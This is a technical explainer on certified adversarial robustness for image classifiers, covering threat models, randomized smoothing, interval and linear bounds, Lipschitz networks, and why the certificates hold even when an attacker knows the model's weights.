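# Certified robustness and the secrecy of the base model

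## What a certificate promises and what the attacker may know

Machine learning research on certified robustness tries to prove mathematically that small changes to an input cannot alter a classifier's answer. It began as a response to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the standard example, in which an image classifier recognises a panda, then labels the same picture a gibbon once someone adds a faint pattern of noise. Many early defences failed once somebody designed an attack against them. A certified defence aims to end that cycle, because a proof also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

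An attacker who has a copy of a neural network can usually find adversarial examples far more easily than one who can only send it pictures. The standard kinds of certificate remain valid even against an attacker with a copy, because they do not depend on keeping the model secret. Some other defences with provable guarantees do depend on a secret model or a hidden key. Several defences, including some of the standard ones, need another kind of protection, such as random numbers that the attacker cannot predict or program code that the attacker cannot change.

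### A certificate for two numbers

The base model, or base classifier, is the trained model that a defence wraps or analyses. For example, a very small base model might take two numbers, x₁ and x₂, compute 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, and output A if the result is positive and B if it is negative. For the input (2, 1), the result is 5, so the model outputs A.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) points out that for a linear classifier like the one here, the distance from an input to the boundary between the classes is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, where w is the weights and b is the constant. Here that is 5 divided by √(3² + 4²), which is 1, so no change of Euclidean length below 1 can turn the A into a B. This is a certificate, a proof that the answer at a given input stays the same for every allowed change to that input. The 1 is the certified radius, the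 size of change up to which the certificate holds at that input.

No formula gives the distance to the boundary for a large neural network, so practical methods compute a safe underestimate. A method is sound if it never issues a certificate when an allowed change could alter the answer. A sound method may still withhold a certificate that would have been true. Li, Xie and Li (2020) explain in *SoK*, a survey of the field, that deciding exactly whether a change could alter the answer is NP-complete for neural networks, and that methods that scale to large networks give up some true certificates for speed. A missing certificate therefore does not prove that an allowed change could alter the answer.

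Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and with a certificate at a stated radius. If a model is right on eight of ten test inputs, and five of those eight have a certified radius of at least 0.5, its certified accuracy at 0.5 is 50%. Cohen and colleagues used randomized smoothing, a defence that answers with the class the base model gives most often under random noise. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, their classifier reached 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 and was right on 67% of unaltered images. A radius of 1.0 covers a change to one pixel by the full 255 brightness steps, or to a thousand pixels by 8 steps each.

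The word "right" in that definition matters because a certificate can also cover a wrong answer. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports smoothing certificates for 70% of ImageNet images at the smaller radius of 0.14, but a certified accuracy of only 56%. The 14-point difference consists of images that the classifier labeled wrongly and whose wrong label provably stays the same within that radius.

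### Allowed changes and attacker knowledge

A threat model sets out the conditions under which a defence is supposed to hold. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, divides it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. With certificates, the goal is almost always to change the answer, but people often conflate capabilities and knowledge. The input threat model is the set of changes an attacker may make to the input, for example all changes of Euclidean length at most 0.5. Attacker knowledge is what the attacker has learned about the defence, such as the method, the weights, any keys and the random draws.

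The usual labels for attacker knowledge are white-box and black-box. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), uses "white-box" for attackers with full knowledge of the system and "black-box" for those with minimal knowledge, who may be able to send queries. Gray-box cases fall in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters. In what follows, a white-box attacker has the model's weights and code, and a black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Zargarbashi and colleagues use "black-box" in a different sense when they apply it to randomized smoothing, because the defender can compute its certificates without looking inside the model. In that sense, the term describes the access the defender needs and implies nothing about what the attacker may see.

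Written out, with F for the complete defended classifier, x for the input and r for the radius, the certificate reads:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r, F(x′) = F(x).

The certificate covers every x′ within r of x, no matter who finds it or how. Suppose an attacker steals the weights, computes the most damaging direction and uses a year of computing time on the search. The search still produces a particular x′, which is either within r of x, where the certificate covers it, or further away, where it is outside the input threat model.

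In the two-number classifier too, knowing the weights saves the attacker a search but does not shorten the distance the attack must cover. A thief who has the weights, 3 and 4, can tell at once that the best attack decreases the two numbers in the ratio 3 to 4, while a black-box attacker must find that direction by trial. From (2, 1), a step of length 1 in that direction leads to (1.4, 0.2), where the formula gives exactly zero, and no shorter step in any direction reaches zero.

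Mangal and colleagues turn this into a theorem about accuracy. They model the attacker as any rule, possibly random, that assigns to each input a change of length at most ε, and the rule may depend on anything. Replacing the attacker's change with the worst possible one within that limit cannot raise accuracy. If the model classifies an input correctly and the input has a certificate at ε, the model still classifies it correctly after the worst change. Accuracy under attack is therefore at least as high as certified accuracy on the unchanged inputs. The theorem assumes that the true label stays the same within distance ε of each input and that inputs with different labels lie at least 2ε apart. A score against a fixed list of known attacks gives no such lower bound, since the next attack may reduce accuracy further.

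This is why work on certified robustness can mainly target white-box attackers with full knowledge of parameters and architecture, as Li and colleagues report, without weakening its proofs.

The guarantee is still local. Carlini and colleagues stress that a proof about one set of examples proves nothing about any other example. A deployed system can address this limit by computing a certificate for each input as it arrives and declining to answer when none is available. An attacker may already have altered the input. If the alteration was no larger than ε and the certificate covers changes up to that size, the original lies inside the certified region, and Mangal and colleagues conclude that it would have received the same answer.

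That argument doesn't cover an attacker who exceeds ε. Moving (2, 1) by a length of 2 in the same direction gives (0.8, −0.6). The formula now yields −5, the answer is B, and the certified radius is again 1. The certificate is true, but it certifies the attacker's result. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, base their criticism of the field on cases like this: a certificate shows neither that the answer is correct nor that the input is clean. They would even limit access to certificates to people the operator trusts with the model, since an attacker can learn from the radii where not to look. Their objection concerns how much a certificate protects, and it applies whether or not the weights are public.

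### Ruling out the change or ruling out the search

A defence can also come with a proof that, although harmful changes may exist, no attacker with specified knowledge and resources can find one. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) defines this kind of robustness through a game. A challenger trains a classifier, draws a fresh input and gives it to the attacker, who may also query the classifier. The attacker wins by returning a slightly altered input that the classifier gets wrong. The classifier is robust if no attacker from a stated class, such as those with realistic computing time, wins much more often than some base rate.

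In the simplest version of the construction, each input carries a digital signature, a short string that only the holder of a secret signing key can feasibly produce but anyone can check with a public key. The classifier rejects any input whose signature does not match, so an attacker who alters the input needs a new signature for it. A valid one exists, and because signatures are short, swapping it in counts as a small change. The attacker could find it by exhaustive search, but not with any realistic amount of computing, as long as the signature scheme is secure. If the signing key leaks, the guarantee no longer holds, even though the classifier's weights are unchanged.

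A certificate quantifies over changes, while the game-based guarantee quantifies over attackers and specifies what they know. The game-based guarantee can therefore be true for an attacker without the key and false for one who has it. When a defence comes with a proof, the quickest check is whether the theorem mentions an attacker and, if so, what it assumes the attacker knows.

One argument for accepting the weaker form is that real attackers have limited computing power. Garg and colleagues observe that the certified literature treats the attacker as computationally unbounded, able to find an adversarial example within the given distance whenever one exists. They show that for some learning problems a classifier can withstand realistic attackers even though an unbounded one would defeat it. They leave open whether anything similar works for practical tasks such as image recognition.

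### Which secrets a defence may keep

Cryptographers settled their own version of this problem with Kerckhoffs's principle, one of a set of rules for military ciphers that Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883. As Petitcolas words it in the encyclopedia entry *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, the security of a system must lie in the choice of its keys only, and designers should treat everything else as public. A secret key, in this sense, is a short, replaceable piece of hidden information that a defence relies on while its method is public.

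Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning. They think it unreasonable to assume that a defence's algorithm will stay secret, even against black-box attackers. They do let the defender hide a small amount of information, provided it is easy to replace, so that the defence can recover from a leak, and impossible to extract, so that an attacker who queries the system learns nothing about it. For example, the defender may draw fresh noise for each input, but may not rely on one fixed random vector added to every output, because an attacker who can guess what an output should have been can recover the vector by subtraction.

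A full set of weights does badly on both tests. Replacing the weights means training again, which is slow and expensive for a large model, and the new model may not shut out an attacker who kept the old one. Carlini and colleagues note that adversarial examples often transfer between models, even when the models differ in architecture and training data. Extraction is also a risk, because every answer the classifier gives depends on the weights and reveals a little about them. NIST lists model extraction as a separate attack class. It also reports that attackers who see only predicted labels can still construct adversarial examples, so they may never need the weights. Keeping the weights secret can still be worthwhile because it makes attacks harder, but it is a poor basis for a proof.

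A short key can do much better, though being short is not enough. The signing key in the construction above passes both tests because a program can generate a new one with little computation, and the security definition for signatures already gives the attacker a supply of valid examples. Keys that training has built into a network are more doubtful. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) applies the two tests to its own key, which controls how the system transforms each image before classifying it. Replacing that key requires retraining the model. The paper's argument that the key resists extraction also assumes that the attacker never sees outputs produced with the correct key, although the extraction test is supposed to allow that access. *Sitatapatra* (2019) claims less for its key. It accepts that an attacker who can query the protected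 system can still build adversarial examples against it, but claims that these no longer work on a system with a different key. In *The Taboo Trap*, Shumailov, Mullins and colleagues (2019) likewise propose changing the key to thwart an attacker who has adapted to it. None of these three defences comes with a certificate.

### Confidentiality, unpredictability and integrity

"Secret" is too blunt a word for what the various guarantees require. Three kinds of protection are worth keeping apart.

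Information is confidential if the attacker does not know it. The signing key must stay confidential for as long as it is in use, and a single leak ends its confidentiality.

Something is unpredictable if the attacker does not know it yet. The main example is the noise in randomized smoothing, which estimates its answer by running the base model on many noisy copies of the input. Zargarbashi and colleagues state the assumption with unusual care. Their attacker has the architecture, the parameters and the clean input, but does not control the computation or know the seed, the number from which a program generates its random draws. The defender draws new noise for every query, after the attacker has committed to an input, so no seed has to stay secret permanently. The timing matters because these certificates hold only with high probability, say 99.9%, and Li and colleagues define that probability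 over randomness independent of the input. An attacker who knew the draws in advance could choose an input to fit them, which would break this independence.

Integrity means that the attacker cannot change something. Every certificate needs it, since the proof concerns one particular classifier. Carlini and colleagues place an attacker who flips bits in the weights outside the scope of defences against adversarial examples. NIST likewise treats control over a model's parameters or its source code, including the random number generator, as a capability, separate from what the attacker knows. Publishing the weights doesn't affect integrity, because reading them doesn't let anyone change the copy that is running. The danger is an attacker who can change the weights, even without being able to read them. If an attacker changes the constant in the two-number classifier from −5 to −11, the classifier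 labels the unchanged input (2, 1) as B, and the certificate of radius 1 describes a classifier that is no longer in use.

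## Why randomized smoothing does not need a secret model

A defender who uses randomized smoothing relies on the class the base model predicts most often for noisy copies of an input, not on its prediction for the input itself. The defender computes the certificate from how often the model predicts that class, without needing to inspect the model's weights.

Call the base model f. The smoothed classifier g is then

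g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest, where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

The notation N(0, σ²I) means that every number in the input, such as the brightness of one colour in one pixel, gets an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The defender fixes the noise level σ in advance and uses the same value for every input. Each run of f on a noisy copy is a vote for a class, and a class's share is the fraction of votes it would get over infinitely many runs.

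Cohen and colleagues proved that if class A has a share of at least p at x, and p is above one half, then g gives the answer A at every point closer to x than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability back to a number of standard deviations. With a noise level of 0.5 and a share of at least 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16. A more general formula also uses an upper bound on the runner-up's share and can give a larger radius. The shorter formula is always safe because the runner-up's share cannot exceed 1 − p.

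### The worst case is a flat boundary

If an attacker moves the input from x to x + δ, the noisy copies are centred on x + δ, where the defender has not counted any votes. Cohen and colleagues therefore consider all functions f that give A a share of at least p around x, and find the worst case, the one that gives A the smallest share around x + δ.

Someone designing f to make the defence fail must label enough of the input space as A to cover 99% of the first cloud, while covering as little of the second as possible. The best points to label as A are those where the second cloud is thin compared with the first. For two bell-shaped clouds of equal width, the ratio of the second density to the first at a point z is exp(a δ·z + b), where a and b do not depend on z and a is positive. This ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of the attacker's move, δ, and increases with that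 distance. The best region to label as A is therefore a half-space, made up of everything on the near side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, implies that no other region containing at least 99% of the first cloud can give A a smaller share of the second cloud than the half-space does. Such a region must replace any part of the half-space it leaves out with points beyond the boundary that carry at least as much of the first cloud. Those points have a higher ratio of second-cloud to first-cloud density than the points they replace, so the exchange cannot lower A's share of the second cloud.

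The rest is a calculation in one dimension. To catch a share p of the first cloud, the boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x. When the attacker moves the centre towards it by a distance ‖δ‖, A's share falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This probability stays above one half until the centre reaches the boundary, at ‖δ‖ = σΦ⁻¹(p), which is the certified radius. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 1.16.

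| Distance the attacker moves the input | Smallest possible share for class A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.63 |
| 1.16 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 |

At a distance of 1, even the worst-case base model gives A about 63% of the votes, so the smoothed answer cannot change.

The two-number classifier, 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, has a straight boundary, which is the worst case the formula assumes. At (2, 1) the boundary is 1 away, or two standard deviations if σ is 0.5. Class A gets a share of Φ(2), about 0.977, and the formula returns 0.5 × 2 = 1, the exact distance. Cohen and colleagues prove that the formula is exact for every linear classifier with two classes. For other base models, the certified radius can be far smaller than the true one. They construct a base model whose smoothed version gives the same answer everywhere, although the formula certifies only a tiny radius at one input.

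### The proof also covers a model written by the attacker

The proof uses only the base model f's share of votes for A at x. It assumes nothing about architecture, training or smoothness, and f may even be random. Because the proof covers every function with that share, the bound still holds when an attacker obtains the weights and learns which function f is.

The guarantee holds even if the attacker supplied the model. Suppose a dishonest supplier trains f so that a small sticker in the corner of a picture turns any label into "gibbon". If a picture has a certified radius of 1.16, no sticker that changes it by less than 1.16 in Euclidean length can alter the smoothed answer. A weakness that close would already have lowered A's share of the votes at the original picture. With σ = 0.5, an attacker can change the answer by moving a distance of 1 only if that share was at most 0.977, so a share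 of 0.99 rules this out.

A hostile supplier can still do plenty of harm. A model that outputs "gibbon" for every input gets large certificates that are true but nearly all useless, because "gibbon" wins every vote. A model that is erratic under noise gets no certificates. The theorem also assumes that the supplier controls only the function f, so it no longer applies if the supplied code can read the random seed and tailor its votes to the coming noise.

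Cohen and colleagues also prove that their radius R is the largest anyone can derive from the votes alone. For any change δ longer than R, some base model has the same vote shares at x but a different smoothed answer at x + δ. A defender who also analysed the weights might be able to prove a larger radius for a particular model.

### How the defender computes the radius

Nobody can calculate the exact share for a large neural network, so the defender estimates it by sampling. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues has four steps:

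1. Run the base model on a few noisy copies of the input, 100 in their experiments, and take the most frequent class as the candidate A.
2. Run it on a much larger fresh batch, 100,000 in their experiments, and count the votes for A.
3. Convert the count into a lower bound p on A's true share.
4. If p is above one half, return A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

The second batch has to be fresh because a class that led in the first may have led partly by luck.

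Step 3 uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. The defender chooses a small failure probability α, usually 0.001. If A received k of n votes, the bound is the true share for A at which the probability of k or more votes would be exactly α. This is the α-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, as written in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026). To reach the example's bound of 0.99, A needs 999 votes out of 1,000, or roughly 9,930 out of 10,000.

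Only the first two steps involve the base model, and in those the defender only sends it inputs and reads the labels it returns. The last two steps are arithmetic on a single count. The defender never needs the model's gradients, weights or a description of its architecture.

Sampling also limits the certified radius. If all n votes go to A, the lower bound is α^(1/n). For 100,000 runs this is about 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. At σ = 0.5 the certified radius therefore cannot exceed roughly 1.9, however robust the classifier is. More noise raises this limit but makes the pictures harder to recognise. In the 2019 experiments on ImageNet, the smoothed classifier was right on 67% of unaltered pictures at σ = 0.25 but only 44% at σ = 1.

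The certificate can be false with probability at most α. *LipNeXt* (2026), a paper on a rival method without random sampling, argues that even a rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable where guarantees must be absolute. This is correct, since no finite number of runs brings α to zero. The paper also argues that lowering the rate takes many more runs, which seems overstated. If A wins 99,000 of 100,000 votes at σ = 0.5, cutting α from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the radius only from about 1.145 to about 1.135. Even when the votes are unanimous, keeping the same radius after this cut takes only twice as many runs.

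A user who wants an answer without a radius needs far fewer runs. With 100 runs, Cohen and colleagues' program took 0.15 seconds per picture, got 65% of ImageNet pictures right and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 runs, it abstained on only 1%. An attacker may be able to force an abstention inside the certified radius by moving the input almost to the edge. This may bring A's share down to just over one half, too close for a small sample to show which class is ahead. The user then gets no answer, even though the smoothed classifier's answer has not changed.

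All of this concerns exact real numbers, which computers only approximate, and noise that the attacker cannot foresee.

### Two meanings of "black-box"

Zargarbashi and colleagues call randomized smoothing a black-box method because the defender only queries the base model, but they still assume that the attacker has the model's weights. They mention as an advantage that a method that needs only queries also works on systems available only through an online interface.

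The defender needs only to query the base model to compute a certificate, and the certificate holds even if the attacker knows the weights. A company that confuses the defender's access with the attacker's might keep its weights secret for the sake of the proof, although the proof doesn't depend on secrecy. A customer who can query a supplier's model but not inspect it can still certify predictions by adding the noise locally, sending the noisy copies and counting the labels. The certificate then covers the customer's own voting system, provided the supplier keeps running the same model.

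Some newer variants give up the query-only property for speed. Lin and colleagues replace most of the noisy runs with a calculation from the network's internals. They approximate the network by a linear function near the input, derive an approximate distribution of its outputs and sample from it. The Clopper–Pearson bound then applies to the approximation. Because the 2019 theorem covers the votes of the actual base model, Lin and colleagues offer a separate argument that their certificates are valid. Publishing the weights does no harm here either, but unlike in ordinary smoothing, the certificate depends on how well the approximation fits the particular network.

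### Certificates built on public models

The theorem holds for any base model, but it gives useful radii only if the model classifies noisy images well. Ordinary classifiers do this badly because they weren't trained on such images. Cohen and colleagues solved the problem by adding noise to the training images, and Lin and colleagues show that certified accuracy falls sharply without that step. Anyone who wanted certificates therefore seemed to have to train a special model.

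*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) removed part of the training burden by placing a denoiser, a network that tries to remove the noise, in front of an existing classifier. In the theorem, f is the denoiser and the classifier together. But the denoiser still needed custom training, and certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 was only 33%.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, built a certified classifier entirely from models that anyone could download, without changing any weights. The denoiser was a 552-million-parameter diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing noise from pictures. The classifier was BEiT large, with 305 million parameters and 88.6% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Their program adds noise to a picture, finds the diffusion step with the same noise level, removes the noise in a single pass and classifies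 the result. A single pass worked better than the usual gradual denoising, which tends to add details that were not in the original picture.

With 10,000 runs per picture, this system reached a certified accuracy of 71.1% at radius 0.5 on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, 14 points higher than any earlier method. It shows that certification can work in practice without a secret model, because an attacker could download both networks and read the short program that joins them without invalidating any certificate. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) later used the same two public models in its experiments.

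The guarantee applies only to the complete voting system. Someone who downloads the same BEiT classifier and runs it once on a clean picture gets no certificate, and Carlini and colleagues note that attacks of length 0.5 often reduce the accuracy of modern classifiers to nearly zero. But a picture altered by such an attack does not change the smoothed classifier's prediction if it lies within the certified radius of the original.

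The noise is so large that the base model's answer on a clean picture has little bearing on the smoothed classifier's answer. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of about 194, while the certificate in the example covers changes of length up to 1.16. Practically none of the noisy copies is close to the original. The base model can therefore be wrong on the clean picture while the smoothed classifier is right and certified, and the reverse can also happen.

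### How much smoothing certifies today

Zargarbashi and colleagues obtained smoothing certificates at radius 0.14 for 70.06% of ImageNet pictures, with a certified accuracy of 56.08%. They used only 2,000 runs per picture, 50 to choose the label and 1,950 to certify it. So few runs are enough because the radius is small. At σ = 0.5, a radius of 0.14 requires a lower bound of only about 0.61 on the winning share. The base model is the ResNet-50 that Cohen and colleagues trained in 2019, so these figures are a baseline rather than a record.

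Most other papers report larger radii.

| Source | Base model | Runs per picture | Test pictures | Certified accuracy at 0.5 | Certified accuracy at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | ResNet-50 trained with noise | 100,000 | 500 | 49% | 37% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | public denoiser and classifier, unchanged | 10,000 | 1,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% |
| Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* | one network trained to see through noise | 100,000 | 500 | 64.0% | 51.2% |
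| Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* | public denoiser, fine-tuned classifier | 10,000 | 100 | 74% | 64% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues, who fine-tuned the classifier on the images that the denoiser distorts most, report the highest figures. They tested only 100 images, so the margin of error is about nine points either way, and their 74% is not clearly better than the 71.1% from 2022. The improvement at radius 1.0 is larger but also uncertain.

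The two figures in a row may also describe two different classifiers, because papers usually report the result at the best noise level for each radius, while a deployed system normally has to use one noise level. Carlini and colleagues' 71.1% at radius 0.5 comes from σ = 0.25, which cannot certify a radius of 1.0 for any picture. At σ = 0.5, their system reaches 54.3% at radius 1.0 but 67.8% at radius 0.5.

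Copies of the 2022 design may not match its results. With smaller public classifiers, Hedayatnia and colleagues measured 62% at radius 0.5, and Lei and colleagues measured 61%. Zargarbashi and colleagues combined a diffusion model with a large BEiT classifier and got 51.6% at σ = 0.5, far below the original's 67.8%. The cause is not obvious.

A system can choose the noise level σ separately for each input instead of using a single one, but doing this carelessly would break the proof. The theorem compares two noise distributions with the same σ, and an attacker who moved the input could also change the σ that the system selects. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) addresses this by treating the choice of σ as a classification problem and smoothing that classifier as well. Each input gets one radius within which the chosen σ stays the same and another within which the label stays the same, and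 the certificate uses the smaller of the two.

Certification still takes a lot of computation. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time to certify the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures at more than 1,500 GPU hours, with 100,000 runs per picture. Faster base models shorten this considerably. Lei and colleagues measured almost four minutes per picture for the 2022 design with 10,000 runs, and six seconds for a version of their own network that reached 62.6% certified accuracy at radius 0.5.

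Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the certification runs with a test that needs a single run, plus 50 for the label. This gives a certified accuracy of 48.5% at radius 0.14, but "certified" has a weaker meaning here. The test may accept a picture whose label an attacker has changed, as long as this happens for at most 5% of inputs on average. That average assumes that the original pictures come from the same source as those used to calibrate the test. An attacker who has the model and can also choose the original pictures could search for ones that the test wrongly accepts, so this weaker guarantee again depends on what the attacker knows.

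## Certificates computed from the weights, and proving them without showing the weights

Randomized smoothing only requires querying the base model, but most other certificates are computed from the model's weights. The defender bounds either the network's output over all allowed inputs or how much the network can amplify a change in its input. Such a certificate remains true even if an attacker obtains the weights. If the weights are kept secret, however, outsiders cannot check the certificate themselves, so they have to trust the provider or ask for a cryptographic proof.

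### Two bounds for one small network

The network in this example takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and has two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂).

ReLU keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. The network then computes a margin, h₁ + h₂ − 1, and outputs A if the margin is positive and B if it is negative. At the input (1, 0), both hidden units equal 1, so the margin is 1 and the output is A.

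Suppose an attacker may move each input by up to 0.3. The allowed inputs form a square, with x₁ between 0.7 and 1.3 and x₂ between −0.3 and 0.3. To certify the answer A, the defender must prove that the margin is positive on the whole square.

Interval bounds are the simplest method. The defender computes the range of each number in the network from the ranges of the numbers that feed into it. On the square, x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and 1.3 + 0.3 = 1.6, and x₁ + x₂ has the same range. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so each hidden unit is at least 0.4, and the margin is at least 0.4 + 0.4 − 1 = −0.2. This lower bound is negative, so the defender gets no certificate.

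This bound is too pessimistic. The first unit falls to 0.4 only when x₂ is 0.3, and the second only when x₂ is −0.3, so no input brings both to 0.4. Interval bounds miss this because they treat the two units as if they vary independently.

Linear bounds preserve it. Instead of a range, the defender carries a formula in x₁ and x₂ through the network. Both units receive positive numbers everywhere on the square, so ReLU changes nothing there, and the margin is

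(x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂) − 1 = 2x₁ − 1.

The smallest allowed x₁ is 0.7, so the margin is at least 0.4 and the defender can certify the answer A.

CROWN, a method from 2018, does this for whole networks. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the basis of many of the best current verification tools. The main difficulty is units whose input could be positive or negative, because no single straight line matches ReLU on both sides of zero. CROWN encloses each such unit between two lines. If the unit's input lies between −1 and 1, the upper line runs from (−1, 0) to (1, 1), and the lower line is either zero throughout or equal to the input. At an input of 0, the upper line gives 0.5 although the unit outputs 0, and gaps like this loosen the final bound.

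CROWN calculates backwards from the output. To find a lower bound, it writes the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden units. It replaces each unit with its lower line if the weight is positive and with its upper line if the weight is negative. It then writes those units' inputs in terms of the previous layer and repeats the replacement until only the network's inputs remain. Finally, it sets each input to the end of its allowed range that makes the formula smallest. Because the two lines for a unit depend on the range of that unit's input, CROWN has to run the whole calculation for every layer in turn. With m layers of n units each, the work grows roughly as m²n³.

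The small network also shows how CROWN can fail to certify an answer that is robust. At (0, 0) the margin is −1 and the answer is B. If the attacker can move each input by up to 0.4, each hidden unit receives a value between −0.8 and 0.8, and the two upper lines add up to x₁ + 0.8, which can reach 1.2. CROWN can therefore only show that the margin is at most 0.2, but certifying B requires a bound below 0. The true margin never rises above −0.2 on that square, so the answer is always B.

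| Input | Answer | Interval bounds certify moves below | Linear bounds certify moves below | The answer really holds for moves below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | A | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (0, 0) | B | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Publishing the weights changes none of these numbers. An attacker who has them can see that, near (1, 0), the margin is 2x₁ − 1, so the best attack is to lower x₁ and leave x₂ unchanged. With moves of up to 0.3, that attack ends at x₁ = 0.7, where the margin is still 0.4. Anyone else who has the weights can repeat the calculation, catch a mistake in it, or compute a certificate for an input the defender never considered.

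### Certificates from a limit on amplification

A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by a distance d never moves its output by more than L times d. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a review from October 2026, explain how this turns into a certificate. A classifier normally computes a score for each class and answers with the class that has the highest score. If L is the Lipschitz constant of the function that computes the scores, then no change of Euclidean length below

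(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L)

can alter the answer. The √2 covers the worst case, in which the leading score falls while its rival rises by the same amount.

With two classes and a single margin, the rule simplifies to dividing the margin by its own Lipschitz constant. In the small network, the step from (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ − x₂, x₁ + x₂) stretches every change by exactly √2. ReLU never stretches a change, and adding the two units stretches it by at most another factor of √2. The margin therefore changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, so at (1, 0), where the margin is 1, the certified radius is 0.5. This radius is exact, because the margin reaches zero at (0.5, 0). The certified disc contains the whole square from the earlier example, whose corners are about 0.42 from the centre. In high dimensions the corners are much further out. For a picture of 150,528 numbers, changing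 every number by 0.3 gives a Euclidean distance of about 116.

Once the defender knows L, each new certificate costs one ordinary run of the network. CROWN has to repeat its analysis for every input.

Finding a useful L is harder. Multiplying the layers' constants always gives a valid limit, but for an ordinarily trained network the product is usually so large that the certified radius is close to zero. The network's real sensitivity may also be high. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of a standard ResNet-56 around one small photograph, and it falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A user therefore can't judge robustness from a large margin without also knowing L.

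Researchers get around this by building networks whose constant is at most 1 by design. The usual building block is an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects its input and so preserves its length. One approach adds a training penalty that makes the weights approximately orthogonal. Another computes the weights from unconstrained numbers, using a formula that always produces an orthogonal matrix. A more recent approach changes the training steps so that each one leads from one orthogonal matrix to another. All three must also reward large margins during training, because a network with L = 1 and tiny margins produces valid but useless certificates.

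Randomized smoothing fits the same pattern. Brau and colleagues point out that applying Φ⁻¹ to a class's share of the votes gives a function with Lipschitz constant 1/σ, whatever the base model is. Because the noise fixes the constant, smoothing doesn't need the weights. Without noise, the defender has to establish the constant from the weights.

### How far the deterministic methods reach

*LipNeXt* (January 2026) trained the largest networks of this kind, with one and two billion parameters. Earlier Lipschitz networks for ImageNet had under 100 million. Each block of the new design multiplies the data by an orthogonal matrix, shifts some channels of the picture by one position, reverses the multiplication, applies another orthogonal matrix and takes the absolute value of some of the results. None of these operations can enlarge a change in the data. The shift replaces the usual learned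 filters because, as the paper proves, a filter on a single channel preserves all distances only if it has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the picture and perhaps flips its sign.

Training uses a fast approximation that lets the matrices drift slightly from orthogonality, so the program resets each one to the nearest orthogonal matrix after every pass through the data. Brau and colleagues note that the method also relies on low-precision arithmetic, so its constant depends on how the computer rounds.

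On ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter network reached 41.2% certified accuracy at radius 0.14 and correctly classified 57.0% of unaltered pictures. A second network of the same size, trained for larger changes, reached 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1, compared with 14.2% for the best earlier Lipschitz model in the comparison. In tests on 400 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, widening the network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels steadily raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, but adding layers beyond 64 gave no further improvement.

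Smoothing still certifies far more pictures. Zargarbashi and colleagues' baseline reached 56% at radius 0.14 with a much smaller network, and Carlini and colleagues' system reached 54.3% at radius 1. But a Lipschitz network's certificate has no failure probability and takes only one run per picture, while smoothing needs thousands. For a system that must answer immediately, that may well be worth the loss in accuracy.

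Certificates of this kind cannot yet be computed for the designs behind today's language models, because attention, their central operation, multiplies parts of the input by one another and so has no finite Lipschitz constant. Several groups have built substitutes for attention that do have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no model using them with certified radii comparable to those of the convolutional networks.

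### What outsiders lose when the weights are secret

A customer who sees only a model's scores can compute the gap between them but not the constant L. Suppose the provider of the small network claimed a constant of 1 instead of 2. The reported radius at (1, 0) would be 1, although the network answers B at (0.4, 0), which is 0.6 away. With two inputs, a customer would soon find that point by trial. With 150,528 inputs, the search could easily fail, and a failed search would not confirm the claim, because no number of queries can cover every allowed combination of inputs.

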